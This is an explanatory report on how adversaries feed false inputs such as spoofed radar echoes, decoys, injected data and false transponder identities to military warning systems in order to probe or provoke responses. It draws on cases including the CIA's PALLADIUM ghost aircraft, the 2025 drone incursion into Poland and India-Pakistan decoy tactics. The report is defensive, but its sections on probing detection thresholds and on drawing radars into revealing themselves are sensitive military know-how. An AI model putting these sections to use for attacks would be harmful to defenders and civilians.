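# False inputs to automated monitoring and military warning systems: how they probe and provoke responses, and how to guard against them

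## How automated warning systems turn a signal into a response

A military warning system consists of the sensors, software and people that detect a possible attack and report it to those who can respond. Some systems guard a single ship or airfield against aircraft and drones, while others cover whole continents and watch for nuclear missile launches. All of them depend on evidence from outside, so an adversary can supply false evidence, such as a radar echo with no aircraft behind it or a message that no sensor sent. The false input is a probe if the sender wants to learn how the system or its operators respond, and a provocation if the sender wants to cause a response that serves its own ends. To guard against either, defenders first need to know how the system turns a signal into a response.

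### From sensor to response

Warning systems use very different equipment to deal with an aircraft flying towards a defended base and a ballistic missile climbing from a distant launch site, but they follow nearly the same steps in both cases. Armed services name and divide these steps differently.

An automated warning system starts with its sensors. An air-defence radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. The earliest evidence of a missile launch usually comes from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket motor. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes the American system, based on a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Strategic Command may since have replaced the instruction, but Hayes judges that the main design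 still holds.

The next step is detection, when something in the data stands out. In its air and missile defence manual, the U.S. Army (2020) uses "detect" to mean noticing an object of possible military interest that nobody has yet recognised. In missile warning, software and operators have to distinguish a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and the satellites already in orbit.

A single detection is of little use, so tracking software joins successive detections into a path that shows an object's position, heading and speed. Two satellites viewing the same rocket plume from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions, and the software can use the path to estimate where the missile will land.

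The next step is to identify the object. An air-defence crew wants to know above all whether an aircraft is friendly. One aid is "identification friend or foe", in which a transponder gives the aircraft a recognisable electronic signature, as the *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) explains (EW stands for electromagnetic warfare). The Army manual also lists the narrower tasks of establishing the type of object, such as a cruise missile, and telling real aircraft from decoys. Missile-warning staff, by contrast, are usually dealing with a real rocket, and have to work out from its direction and place of origin whether it threatens anyone or is a test or a satellite launch.

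The system must then combine reports from different sensors. If two radars track the same aircraft, the display should show only one aircraft. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile some minutes after the satellites do. Because the radars and satellites rely on different physical effects, agreement between them provides independent confirmation.

Assessment turns this combined picture into a judgement about danger. In air defence, this means estimating the likely target and time of arrival, and choosing a weapon. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, makes the judgement for an attack on North America, using information from the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. American and Canadian staff run the center around the clock, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022).

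A crew may respond to the aircraft by firing an interceptor missile on the order of whichever commander has the authority to engage. The response to a strategic missile warning begins with messages and conference calls and can escalate to the launch of nuclear weapons.

The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Kill Chain & the EW Framework*, a course text, calls the air-defence version of this chain "sequential and brittle" because each link needs the one before it. The text discusses this in terms of an attacker who wants to break a link to stay hidden, but the same dependence helps someone who wants to be noticed. Once a false item has been accepted as a detection, the system tracks and assesses it exactly as it would a real one, unless a later step compares it with other evidence.

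### The detection threshold and its two errors

Every radar echo arrives mixed with random noise. The software compares the strength of each sample with a detection threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system reports a threat. The radar can miss a real target if its echo falls below the threshold, or can report a target that does not exist if noise alone rises above it.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the system to miss more weak echoes from real targets. Lowering it does the reverse. Because the strongest noise is stronger than the weakest real echo, a threshold set anywhere between the two lets some noise through or misses some targets, and usually does both. A person watching a screen will make the same two kinds of mistake. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, describes an observer who answers "present" once the evidence passes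 an internal criterion.

Only a better sensor reduces both misses and false alarms at once. In the experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants looked for faulty products with the help of one of two alarms. Both alarms were evenly balanced between misses and false alarms, but the one that was better at telling faulty products from sound ones was wrong in one case out of ten, compared with three out of ten for the other.

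A radar's ability to tell real objects from noise depends mostly on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Detection Theory* gives a common goal of detecting an object with a steady echo nine times in ten, with a one-in-a-million chance that noise alone crosses the detection threshold. That takes a signal about twenty times as powerful as the noise. If the object's echo fluctuates, the signal must be more than a hundred times as powerful as the noise. A radar can reach these ratios by adding up many pulses from the same object, and a hundred pulses combined in the most efficient way improve the ratio a hundredfold. But the radar then has to dwell on that object for longer, and a defender under attack has very little time.

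*Introduction to Radar Systems* (O'Donnell, 2002) describes radars that adjust the threshold at each point to match their estimate of the surrounding noise. This keeps the false alarm rate steady in uniform conditions, but at the sharp edge of a rain cloud the estimate is wrong and false alarms increase. A strong target can also raise the threshold nearby and hide a weaker target.

A warning system as a whole has a threshold, as does each of its sensors. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, worked through a hypothetical case for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. In this case, an attack means at least twenty missile launches within five minutes, and the sensors detect each launch with a probability of 0.7. A system that issues a warning at the eleventh detection within five minutes will catch such an attack about 95% of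 the time. If the sensors also produce twenty false detections an hour at random, eleven will fall within the same five minutes often enough to cause about 1.5 false warnings a year. At fifty false detections an hour, there will be about 3,000 false warnings a year, so a modest decline in sensor performance can make the system unusable. Raising the threshold reduces false warnings but lets an attacker launch more missiles without causing a warning, from ten with the threshold at eleven to eighteen with the threshold at nineteen.

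Turner's calculations also show how much the number of false warnings depends on merging reports correctly. If the software mistakes every natural disturbance for two launches, false warnings rise from 2 a year to 149, even though the number of false detections stays the same. If it counts each disturbance as three launches, false warnings rise to more than a thousand a year.

All these figures depend on the assumption that false detections arise by chance. That is reasonable for detections caused by aurora or faulty electronics, but an adversary can choose when false detections arrive and how many arrive together. A low false-alarm rate over years of quiet operation is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist deception.

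The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of a late or false warning. According to the instruction that Hayes analyses, the rate of "anomalous" reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero. For regional ("theatre") warning, where missiles may arrive within minutes, US commanders put speed first and accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports". For strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear retaliation, the same instruction requires "unambiguous" information. Hayes considers this requirement close to wishful thinking because real warning data are normally degraded.

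### False alarms, fabricated alarms and jamming

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist, whatever the cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) recounts how, in 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip at NORAD put false attack signals on screens at two other American command centres; checks against other sources disproved them within a minute or two. A fabricated alarm is a false alarm that someone caused on purpose. It may look identical to an accidental one to the person at the console, but whoever caused it can watch how the operators respond and adjust.

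Different methods of fabricating an alarm affect different points in the chain. A decoy is a real object built to be mistaken for something else. For example, an aircraft may tow one to draw a missile's seeker away from itself. The sensor measures the decoy accurately, and the error occurs later, when the object is identified.

Spoofing is the transmission of a signal that imitates a genuine one, such as a radar echo, a satellite navigation signal or an aircraft's identity broadcast, and it needs no physical object. The *EW Glossary of Terms* describes a device called a digital radio frequency memory, which captures a radar's own pulse and sends back an altered copy, so that the radar shows a target in empty sky. Turner used "spoofing" more broadly, for any false signature that a warning system takes for a threat, which would include decoys. The narrower sense is more useful to defenders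 because they can expose a decoy by inspecting it but have no object to inspect when an echo is spoofed.

Data injection bypasses the sensors. An intruder places false data in a network, database or message stream further along, so the display may show an attack even though every radar and satellite is working properly. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, gives the example of a cyberattack that transmits false data to an early warning system. It also raises the possibility of a deepfaked superior joining the conference call in which officers assess an alarm.

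Jamming "raises the noise floor until real returns vanish", in the words of the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, so the system misses threats. Deception adds false returns, which cause false alarms, but a flood of them can also overload a radar's processing and hide real targets. Jamming also tends to reveal that it is happening, and Turner pointed out that a deliberate attempt to degrade a warning system can itself count as a sign that an attack is coming.

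### Degrees of automation

The harm a false input can do depends partly on what the machine is allowed to do with it. At the lowest level of automation, the machine shows a track and leaves the rest to people. At the next level, it makes recommendations, for instance by ranking threats or proposing a weapon. Above that, it acts unless someone stops it, and at the highest level it acts alone.

These degrees describe a single step in the chain better than a whole system. An air-defence unit may let software classify every track and still require an officer to order each shot. An older US Army manual, *FM 44-100-2*, describes a command system that operators can configure to sort, classify and correlate tracks automatically, while still allowing a person to intervene. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on a US request for software that fuses radar,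 imagery and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The same alerts are meant to serve an analyst who makes each decision, a person who supervises and can step in, or a fully automated process. The results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

An automated response is any action that follows from a system's assessment without a fresh human decision. Examples include firing a weapon, switching on a radar, changing it from searching the sky to following one target, and sending an alert to another unit. Actions short of firing matter because outsiders can observe them. Air-defence units practise emission control, which means keeping radars silent to avoid giving away their position, and the Army manual describes holding them back until the last moment of an engagement. A radar that switches on automatically in response to a false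 input undoes that precaution. An aircraft with the right receivers can record the radar's signal from a distance, so the adversary can learn something even if nobody fires.

People who follow fixed procedures can be as predictable as automated systems. *Defensive Watch* describes NORAD's routine for foreign missile launches in 1985. Sensors sent launch data automatically, the command director at once contacted sensor sites around the world, and the Pentagon simultaneously opened a "Missile Display Conference" with the other command posts. The 2011 instruction even scripts the words of the first voice report, including how often to repeat them and when to poll the listeners. Scripts prevent confusion when minutes count, but they also make the response predictable unless someone departs from them. A Soviet duty officer departed from procedure in 1983 when he declined to pass on a satellite's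 false report of five American missiles.

### Why speed is a problem for the defender

Most safeguards against false inputs take time, such as observing longer with radar, waiting for a second sensor, making a telephone call, or giving a person time to think. Removing these steps lets a system respond faster to a real missile, but it may then respond just as fast to a fabricated one.

In the theatre warning procedures that Hayes describes, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action is a small safeguard, more against operator mistakes than deception, but it can be dropped when an adversary has the most reason to interfere.

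Turner's way of easing the problem was to match the response to the strength of the warning. A low-level warning would only put strategic forces on alert. An intermediate one would send bombers into the air, and only the highest could lead to retaliation before the incoming missiles landed. The acceptable rate of false warnings could then differ at each level, depending on how much harm a mistaken response would do. An active missile defence would help too, because commanders who can shoot down some of the incoming missiles can require more evidence before ordering a more severe response.

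Setting the highest threshold for the most serious response is sound, but it leaves the mildest responses, such as putting forces on alert, with the lowest threshold. A false input can trigger these responses most easily, and an adversary may be able to observe the alert.

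## Recognising a false input sent to study the response

An adversary that wants to learn how a warning system behaves needs an input it controls, a reaction it can observe, and a way to link the two. The reaction could be a radar switching on, a fighter taking off or a minister's statement to the press. Linking it to the input is often hardest, because warning systems respond to ordinary traffic all day and most of the reactions an outsider sees are unrelated to the false input.

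A real input can also be used to study the response. In the early 1960s, an American reconnaissance aircraft over the Sea of Japan suddenly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed back while a nearby US station listened for whether Soviet radar crews would report the change. They did, so the Americans knew that the crews could measure height as well as direction and distance. Poteat (2014), a former CIA engineer whose group ran such flights, describes this one in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*. His group later probed Soviet radars with simulated aircraft.

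### Project PALLADIUM

Eugene Poteat worked on OXCART, a spy plane meant to fly at more than three times the speed of sound. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 in May 1960, President Eisenhower ruled out further flights over Soviet territory unless the CIA could prove that the new plane would be invisible to Soviet radar. Poteat's group used aircraft flying near the border to measure the radars' power and coverage, but it also needed to know how sensitive the receivers were and how skilled their operators. It could not measure either from the radars' transmissions, so it had to show the operators something and find out whether they noticed.

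PALLADIUM spoofed radar echoes so that a "ghost" aircraft appeared on the operator's screen. Because the group already knew the radar's power and coverage, it could give the ghost an echo of any size and fly it along any path.

Poteat writes that "the real trick" was discovering which ghosts the Soviet crews could see. After considering several possible reactions, the group found that it could monitor certain communications links on which the Soviets reported what they were tracking. *Engineering in the CIA*, an earlier version of the memoir, adds that these reports came through in real time, which made it easy to match each one to a ghost. Every operation therefore had a CIA team to create the ghost and a National Security Agency team to listen, with military support. The teams worked from ground bases, ships and submarines around the world.

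During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the group wanted to measure the radar that guided the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile. A US destroyer off the Cuban coast created a ghost that looked like an American fighter about to fly over the island. The team expected this provocation to make the Soviets track the ghost with their early-warning radar and then switch on the SA-2 radars in preparation for firing. To probe what those radars could detect, a submarine in Havana Bay would surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different known sizes into the ghost's path. The smallest sphere that the SA-2 crews reported would correspond to the smallest aircraft they could track.

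Cuban fighters took off to intercept the intruder, and the team kept the ghost just ahead of them. Then the listeners heard a Cuban pilot tell his controllers that he had the aircraft in sight and was about to fire. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the ghost off. Poteat does not explain what the pilot thought he saw, or whether he was looking at the sky or a radar screen. But the pilot was looking for an aircraft that his own side had already reported, so his sighting was weak evidence that the radar track was real.

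The group concluded that Soviet radars were excellent, that their operators were proficient, and that they would detect OXCART as soon as it came over the horizon. Poteat admits that this surprised nobody by then. The more useful result was an estimate of how small an aircraft's radar echo would have to be to escape detection. American designers later achieved an echo that small with the F-117 stealth fighter.

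The team knew the operation was risky. Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before, and the Americans expected that Cuban or Soviet forces would not hesitate to attack a US ship. Poteat says little about a larger danger. The operation simulated an American military flight over Cuba when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to nuclear war. It was designed to make missile crews prepare to fire, and Soviet and Cuban commanders could not know that it was only a measurement.

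All this comes from Poteat, who devised the scheme and published his accounts of it decades later. He does not name either ship, give an exact date or publish any of the measurements. His two versions agree on the main events, although only the later one mentions the freighter. They are good evidence that the CIA did this kind of probing, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

The story also suggests signs a defender might look for. An aircraft is suspicious if it stays just out of its pursuers' reach and vanishes as they are about to fire, especially if small unexplained objects appear along its path while a foreign ship waits offshore. Each sign can have an innocent cause, so the defender needs to record them together and compare them with earlier incidents.

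People who know about deception can also suspect it where there is none. In August 1964 the US destroyer *Maddox* reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Poteat's superiors asked whether someone could have spoofed its radar in the same way. Poteat asked about the weather, lightning, the boats' speed and other ships nearby, but got no answers. After an hour he decided to take the radar operator's word that there were boats. By the next morning President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam. Poteat later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas that night, and that the echoes had never formed steady tracks towards the ships. He concluded that no torpedo boats had attacked.

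### How few reactions a prober needs

Suppose a radar crew reacts to any echo at or above a certain strength, and a prober knows only that this threshold is one of 16 levels. The prober sends an echo at level 8. If the crew reacts, the threshold is between 1 and 8, and if not, it is between 9 and 16. Each further test at the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities again, so four clean yes-or-no reactions are enough to find the threshold. Ten would be enough for 1,024 levels, so a defender gains little by choosing an unusual or finely graded threshold.

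Some reactions reveal more than whether an input was detected. Off Cuba, the Americans planned to release spheres of several sizes and listen to the crews describe what they saw. A full description could reveal, in a single pass, the smallest sphere the crews were able to detect.

The search is this quick only if the crew reacts whenever an echo reaches the threshold and at no other time, and if the prober sees every reaction. Defenders can interfere with each condition.

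Hiding a crew's reactions makes it harder for a prober to find out how strong a false echo must be to cause one. If the prober can see only half of the reactions, seeing none may mean that the echo was too weak or that the crew reacted unseen. A prober with no prior expectation has to send the same echo five times and see no reaction to be at least 95% sure that it was too weak, because a crew that was reacting would go unseen five times in a row only once in 32. One visible reaction still proves that the echo was strong enough, so the whole search takes about 14 inputs on average, instead of four when every reaction is visible. If the prober can see no reactions, it learns nothing however many inputs it sends.

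A defender can hide reactions by sending reports over cables instead of by radio, or by keeping radars off and relying on sensors that only receive. But cables can't serve ships at sea or moving units, and a radar that is off detects nothing. A hidden response also does nothing to deter the intruder, who may conclude that nobody noticed or dared to act.

An unpredictable delay before reacting makes it harder for a prober to tell a reaction from routine activity. A fixed delay helps little, since the prober can learn to allow for it. A radar might, for example, switch on for routine reasons about once an hour, at random. If it always reacts to an intruder within half a minute, a switch-on in that time is almost certainly a reaction, because the chance of a routine one is under 1%. If the reaction can come at any time within an hour, the chance of a routine switch-on in that time rises to 63%.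 The prober would then need to send the same input seven times, and see the radar switch on within the hour every time, to be 95% sure that the crew was reacting.

Delaying a radar's response to an approaching aircraft by an hour would make it useless for air defence. Delay suits slower reactions, such as moving a missile battery, changing a patrol route or publishing an account of the incident.

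**Varying reactions.** Suppose the crew now reacts to only three-quarters of the echoes above its threshold, and to a quarter of those below it. A prober who repeats each test and takes the majority result must send nine echoes at each of the four steps to get each answer right 95% of the time. That makes 36 inputs, and the search will still end at the wrong level nearly one time in five. More careful statistics would reduce the number of inputs somewhat, but it would stay well above four.

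In this example the defender has to ignore a quarter of the real threats it detects, which no commander would accept when the reaction is to intercept an attack. The defender would do better to vary reactions that protect nobody directly, such as which of several radars takes over a track or which base sends an aircraft. It can also change the threshold from time to time so that the prober's results go out of date, but each change brings more missed threats or more false alarms. Variation also makes a system harder for its own operators to understand and test.

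Forcing the prober to create 36 odd echoes instead of four also makes the probing easier to notice, but only if someone keeps records over weeks and looks for a series of similar inputs that differ mainly in one respect, such as size, height or distance from the border.

### False aircraft identities over the South China Sea

Probing is much harder to establish when only the input is visible. Flight-tracking websites collect the identity codes that aircraft routinely broadcast, along with the aircraft's positions. From August 2025 a large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights broadcasting other aircraft's codes, according to a Reuters analysis in the Taipei Times. The Centre for International Law's *South China Sea News No. 149* (2026) dates the report to 26 February 2026.

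Most of the flights left from the Chinese island of Hainan, and many headed towards the Philippines or down the coast of Vietnam. The drone usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo plane, but sometimes as a British Typhoon fighter, a North Korean airliner or an executive jet. On one flight in August it began as the Typhoon, switched to three other identities within about 20 minutes, and landed as the Belarusian plane. On 18 November the real Belarusian plane took off for Tehran while the drone was using its code.

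This is hard to explain as a mistake. A miscoded transponder might broadcast one wrong identity for months, but it would not change identity repeatedly in mid-flight. The tracking company Flightradar24, whose data Reuters used, also thought a programming error unlikely. China's defence ministry did not respond to questions.

The purpose is less clear. Analysts told Reuters that China might be testing ways to confuse opponents in a war over Taiwan, although the false codes were unlikely to fully deceive air traffic controllers or military radars. Someone may also have been recording how Vietnamese, Philippine or American forces reacted, but Reuters reported no evidence of that. From mid-December the drone also flew under false identities in north-west China, where it had few foreign defences to study. Those flights look more like a trial of China's own equipment than a probe.

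China has accused the United States of similar behaviour. Liu's *US spy planes posing as airliners ‘serious threat’ in South China Sea* reports that in September 2020 the Chinese foreign ministry said the US Air Force had impersonated civilian aircraft at least 100 times that year. A Beijing think tank said that US spy planes had posed as Malaysian aircraft on flights over the Paracel Islands, the Taiwan Strait and the Yellow Sea. Malaysia had not confirmed this. If the complaint is accurate, the obvious motive would be to hide surveillance flights, which again differs from testing a response. Defenders can catch some false identities by checking whether the same aircraft appears in two places at once, but only authenticating the broadcasts would fix the underlying weakness.

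### The drones that entered Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, Russian drones flew into Poland for about seven hours. Most were Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood aircraft that Russia often uses as decoys. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r* (2026) reports that a missile from a Dutch F-35 hit a house in the village of Wyryki. Early reports had blamed debris or a Polish F-16.

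The number of drones depends on who was counting, and when:

| Date | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 19, then 21 | Airspace violations that Polish authorities announced |
| September 2025 | 16 places | Wreckage found in the first days |
| November 2025 | 23 | Drones that crossed the border, according to a Polish general |
| March 2026 | 24 places | Wreckage found by then |
| October 2026 | More than 30, at 27 places | Drones that investigators found on the ground |

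These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the early ones came from what the defenders detected during the night and the later ones from wreckage, which people kept finding for months. The early count was uncertain. The Republic's *NATO’s first battle with Russian drones inside its own borders* reported that NATO's commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, could not say the next day whether there had been 20 drones or 10. European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026) mentions a drone recently found in a mine near Konin. General Maciej Klisz gave the count of 23 and also said that some of the drones carried explosives, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment*.

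The best figure for how many drones came down in Poland is therefore more than 30. The first announcements gave a lower number, which suggests that the defenders missed some drones or counted several as one, though some of the wreckage may date from other nights. The difference could be valuable to Russia, because a sender that knows how many drones crossed the border can compare that number with the defender's announcement and estimate how many went undetected. Polish prosecutors have withheld some details, including three of the 27 locations and which drones the fighters shot down.

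#### Probe or accident?

Russia denied targeting Poland and accused Warsaw of spreading "myths" (Tenisheva, 2025, *With Drones Over Poland, Russia Carries Out Boldest Test of Western Defenses*). Russian officials also implied that the drones could not fly far enough to reach Polish targets (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). The wreckage disproves the argument about range but leaves open the possibility that the drones strayed, a claim Belarus supported by blaming electronic jamming.

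Polish officials thought there were too many drones for an accident. Foreign minister Radek Sikorski told reporters that one or two might have malfunctioned, but that 19 doing so "defies imagination". The Strategist's *With drone incursion, Russia pushes against the thickest part of NATO’s shield* points out that earlier violations had usually involved single drones that crashed just inside the border. But this argument assumes that the drones would have gone astray independently. Officials and analysts told Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand, in *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*, that Russia often programs drones in bulk, so 19 or 20 that met the same jamming could all have reacted the same way.

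The distance flown is better evidence of intent. One drone came down about 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border, and a senior Ukrainian official told Lillis and colleagues that he had never seen such large deviations in more than three years of war. Thomas Withington, an expert in electronic warfare, told the Associated Press (carried by Newsday, 2025) that a jammed drone would normally land or turn back. He argued that a drone continuing on its internal navigation could have got so deep into Poland only if Russia had given it a mission there. But a senior Western intelligence official told Lillis and colleagues that the flight paths looked like those of lost drones trying to recover a satellite signal.

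Other evidence fits either explanation. Many of the drones had extra fuel tanks instead of explosives, which *Testing the Threshold* (van den Berg and Stijnman, 2025) cites as evidence that the incursion was calculated. Extra fuel would help a drone reach Poland, but also western Ukraine, where Russia was attacking that night. Unarmed drones would let Russia test Polish defences with less risk of killing anyone, but Russia also sends many unarmed drones into Ukraine. The incursion came just before Zapad-2025, a joint Russian and Belarusian military exercise. *Moscow Downplays Drone Incursion on Poland* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025) finds the timing hard to attribute to chance, but accepts that Russia's claim of an accident "cannot be disproven".

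Rzeczpospolita reported that some of the drones carried Polish SIM cards. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan to target Poland* (2025) reported that investigators had found similar cards months earlier in Russian drones shot down over Ukraine, which the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express took as a sign of preparations against Poland and Lithuania. A modem on a Polish network could let a drone report its position from inside Poland, which would help the sender link each flight to the response. But a foreign card might also work over Ukraine by roaming, so its presence does not prove where the drone was meant to go.

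The best evidence for an accident is that Belarus warned Poland that drones were coming. Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones* (2025) reports that Poland's army chief confirmed this. A warning would spoil a test of whether Poland could detect the drones unaided, but it would matter less if Russia wanted to see how Poland and NATO would respond once they knew. The warning could also have been meant to make a deliberate incursion look accidental. Such theories are hard to rule out because they can explain away any evidence of an accident as part of the plan.

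A week after the incursion, Western officials were still divided over whether it was deliberate, and one senior US military official put the odds at "50-50". Polish military prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026 because they could not identify who had ordered the attack, not because they had found it was accidental. Most of the file is secret, including the part on motive, but according to Rzeczpospolita, investigators lean towards a deliberate attempt to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

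On the public evidence, a deliberate incursion seems more likely than an accident, mainly because of how far the drones flew and what investigators reportedly believe, though this is far from proven. Flight plans recovered from the wreckage could settle the question if they contained destinations inside Poland, but the authorities have published none.

Whether or not Russia planned the incursion, it could learn from it by seeing which aircraft took off, how long NATO took to agree on a response and how openly the allies disagreed. Within days, Poland called for formal consultations with its allies and NATO announced a new air defence mission, Eastern Sentry. Defenders should therefore review what each incident exposed without waiting to establish intent, which matters more for diplomacy and retaliation.

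#### Later incursions

Liang reports that a single Russian drone entered Romania on 13 September 2025, the eleventh such incident there by the Romanian defence ministry's count, and that three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace later that month. Jamming of a cheap drone's navigation could not explain the Estonian incident, because the fighters had pilots. Reuters' *Ukraine says Russia drone incursion part of pressure plan against West* (2025) noted that unidentified drones also shut down air traffic in parts of Denmark in late September. It was unclear who had sent them.

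The encyclopedia article *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland* says that three Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia flew into Latvia in May 2026, reportedly because of jamming. Ukraine had no evident reason to test the defences of a country that supports it, so this is a fairly clear case of several drones going astray together. The accident still contributed to a political crisis that brought down Latvia's prime minister.

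## Recognising false inputs sent to draw fire or wear down the defence

An adversary that knows how a defence reacts can send false inputs to exploit its reactions. The most dangerous use would be to start a war, but the usual aims in wartime are more modest. The sender may want air-defence crews to reveal their positions, fire weapons they can't quickly replace, or hear so many alarms that they stop responding. One cheap drone can serve all three aims in a single night, so defenders often learn more from tracking which positions they have revealed, how much ammunition they have used and whether crews are becoming less attentive than from examining the drone.

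### Making a defence reveal itself

A false input only has to look like a target worth shooting at to make a crew switch on its radar. Once the radar transmits, an anti-radiation missile can follow the signal back to its source.

Israel used drones in this way on 9 June 1982 against Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) draws on interviews with David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force. Drones went in first to make the Syrians turn on their radars, and F-4 fighters then attacked with anti-radiation missiles. The magazine reports that 19 batteries were destroyed within two hours and no Israeli aircraft were lost. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016) puts the number at 15 of 19 and notes that details are still classified.

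Ivry said that Israel already knew where every battery was that morning, because its drones had been following them. It was therefore too late for the Syrians to hide them better that day. If the batteries had kept their radars off, the missiles would have had no signal to follow, but the batteries could hardly have fired at the aircraft.

#### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India reportedly did something similar in its four-day conflict with Pakistan, which began on the night of 6–7 May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan in response to an attack that had killed 26 civilians in Kashmir. On 9–10 May India hit Pakistani air bases. According to The Week's *Inside India's SEAD mission* (SEAD is "suppression of enemy air defences"), India first sent pilotless aircraft disguised as fighters. Pakistan turned on its radars and moved launchers of its Chinese-supplied HQ-9 missile system into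 action to shoot them down, which let India detect both. India then launched loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and dive into it, against Pakistani command and control systems. It also fired about 15 BrahMos cruise missiles at the bases.

This account comes from the Indian news agency ANI and its unnamed defence sources. The Week gives no number, type or route for the dummy aircraft.

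Pakistani accounts say that Indian drones did not provoke Pakistan into exposing its air-defence radars. *How Pakistan thwarted India's attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025), published by The News, quotes an unnamed defence source as saying that India sent over 200 drones between 7 and 10 May. They included Israeli-made Harops and Harpys, which pick up a radar's signal, report its position and attack it. The source said Pakistan switched off its air-defence radars while the drones were flying, jammed most of the drones and shot down others with anti-aircraft guns, whose radars were also off.

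Ahmad (2026), a research assistant at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, also writes that Pakistan held its fire to conceal its positions. In Ahmad's account, Pakistan put out decoy radars, waited for the drones to use up their endurance, and shot them down with guns once they dropped below 3,000 feet. Ahmad counts 78 Indian drones in the first two days and says that none of those launched on 10 May reached its target.

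The Indian and Pakistani accounts mostly describe different things. ANI's sources described imitation fighters and radars that came on, while the two Pakistani accounts describe attack drones and radars that stayed off, and neither mentions imitation fighters. Both sides could be partly right, since a crew that can ignore a small drone may feel it has to switch on its radar for what looks like a fighter, especially with missiles on the way. But no published evidence shows that this happened.

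India and Pakistan also each say that their own deception worked and the other's failed, so neither is a reliable source on the results. The source who spoke to The News said that Pakistani drones drew fire from India's Russian-built S-400 missile system on 9–10 May and relayed its position, allowing a Pakistani fighter to destroy one of the system's radars at Adampur.

They do agree on the general method. Ahmad says that India sent drones partly to gauge Pakistan's response and find its camouflaged radars. Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), which is sympathetic to India, says that Pakistan fired mostly small drones, chiefly to saturate and map India's defences, and at one point sent more than 600 at once. The Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases are also well established, because images of the damage have appeared, but those images are not evidence that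 decoys helped the missiles get through. The claims that India used dummy aircraft and Pakistan used decoy radars are still uncorroborated. The claim that Pakistan held its fire is only slightly better supported, because the two accounts of it may come from the same officials.

#### Signs and countermeasures

A crew facing a decoy may see an aircraft that comes close enough to require a response but attacks nothing, while other aircraft or drones wait further back. A strike on a radar minutes after it switches on is stronger evidence of a decoy, though it comes too late for that crew. If the adversary keeps attacking radars that have just transmitted but not silent ones nearby, it is probably locating its targets by their signals.

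Keeping radars off is the cheapest countermeasure because it needs no new equipment, but the defender gives up most of its long-range fire, and the approaching aircraft may be real. A commander can reduce both risks by having one radar search on behalf of several batteries that keep theirs off, preferably one that can move afterwards or whose position the adversary already knows.

Guns with optical sights can deal with small drones in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment reports that India's old L-70 and Zu-23 guns, which the army had been waiting to replace, proved cheap and effective against them. But guns protect only what is near them. Decoy radars cost more than keeping real radars silent, but the adversary may waste weapons on the decoys.

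### Making a defence spend scarce weapons

Russia mixes decoys with the armed drones it sends into Ukraine so that Ukrainian crews will waste ammunition and attention on them. The best known decoy is the Gerbera, the foam drone that also flew into Poland. It imitates the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Sebastian and Cotovio report in *Can NATO innovate fast enough to counter Russia's growing drone threat?* that Ukrainian military intelligence believes a Gerbera costs around $10,000. Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV* reports that the agency also says a Gerbera costs a tenth as much as the armed drone. If both estimates are right, an armed drone costs about $100,000.

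Decoys soon became a large part of Russia's drone production. ABC News' *Operation False Target* described a plant that was making about 40 unarmed drones a day in late 2024 and only about 10 armed ones. The share of decoys in attacks has been lower. Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put it at about 40% in October 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 3,065 strike drones among the 5,131 launched that month, leaving 40% as decoys. For April 2026, *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026) gives 4,335 strike drones out of 6,583, so decoys made up at most about a third.

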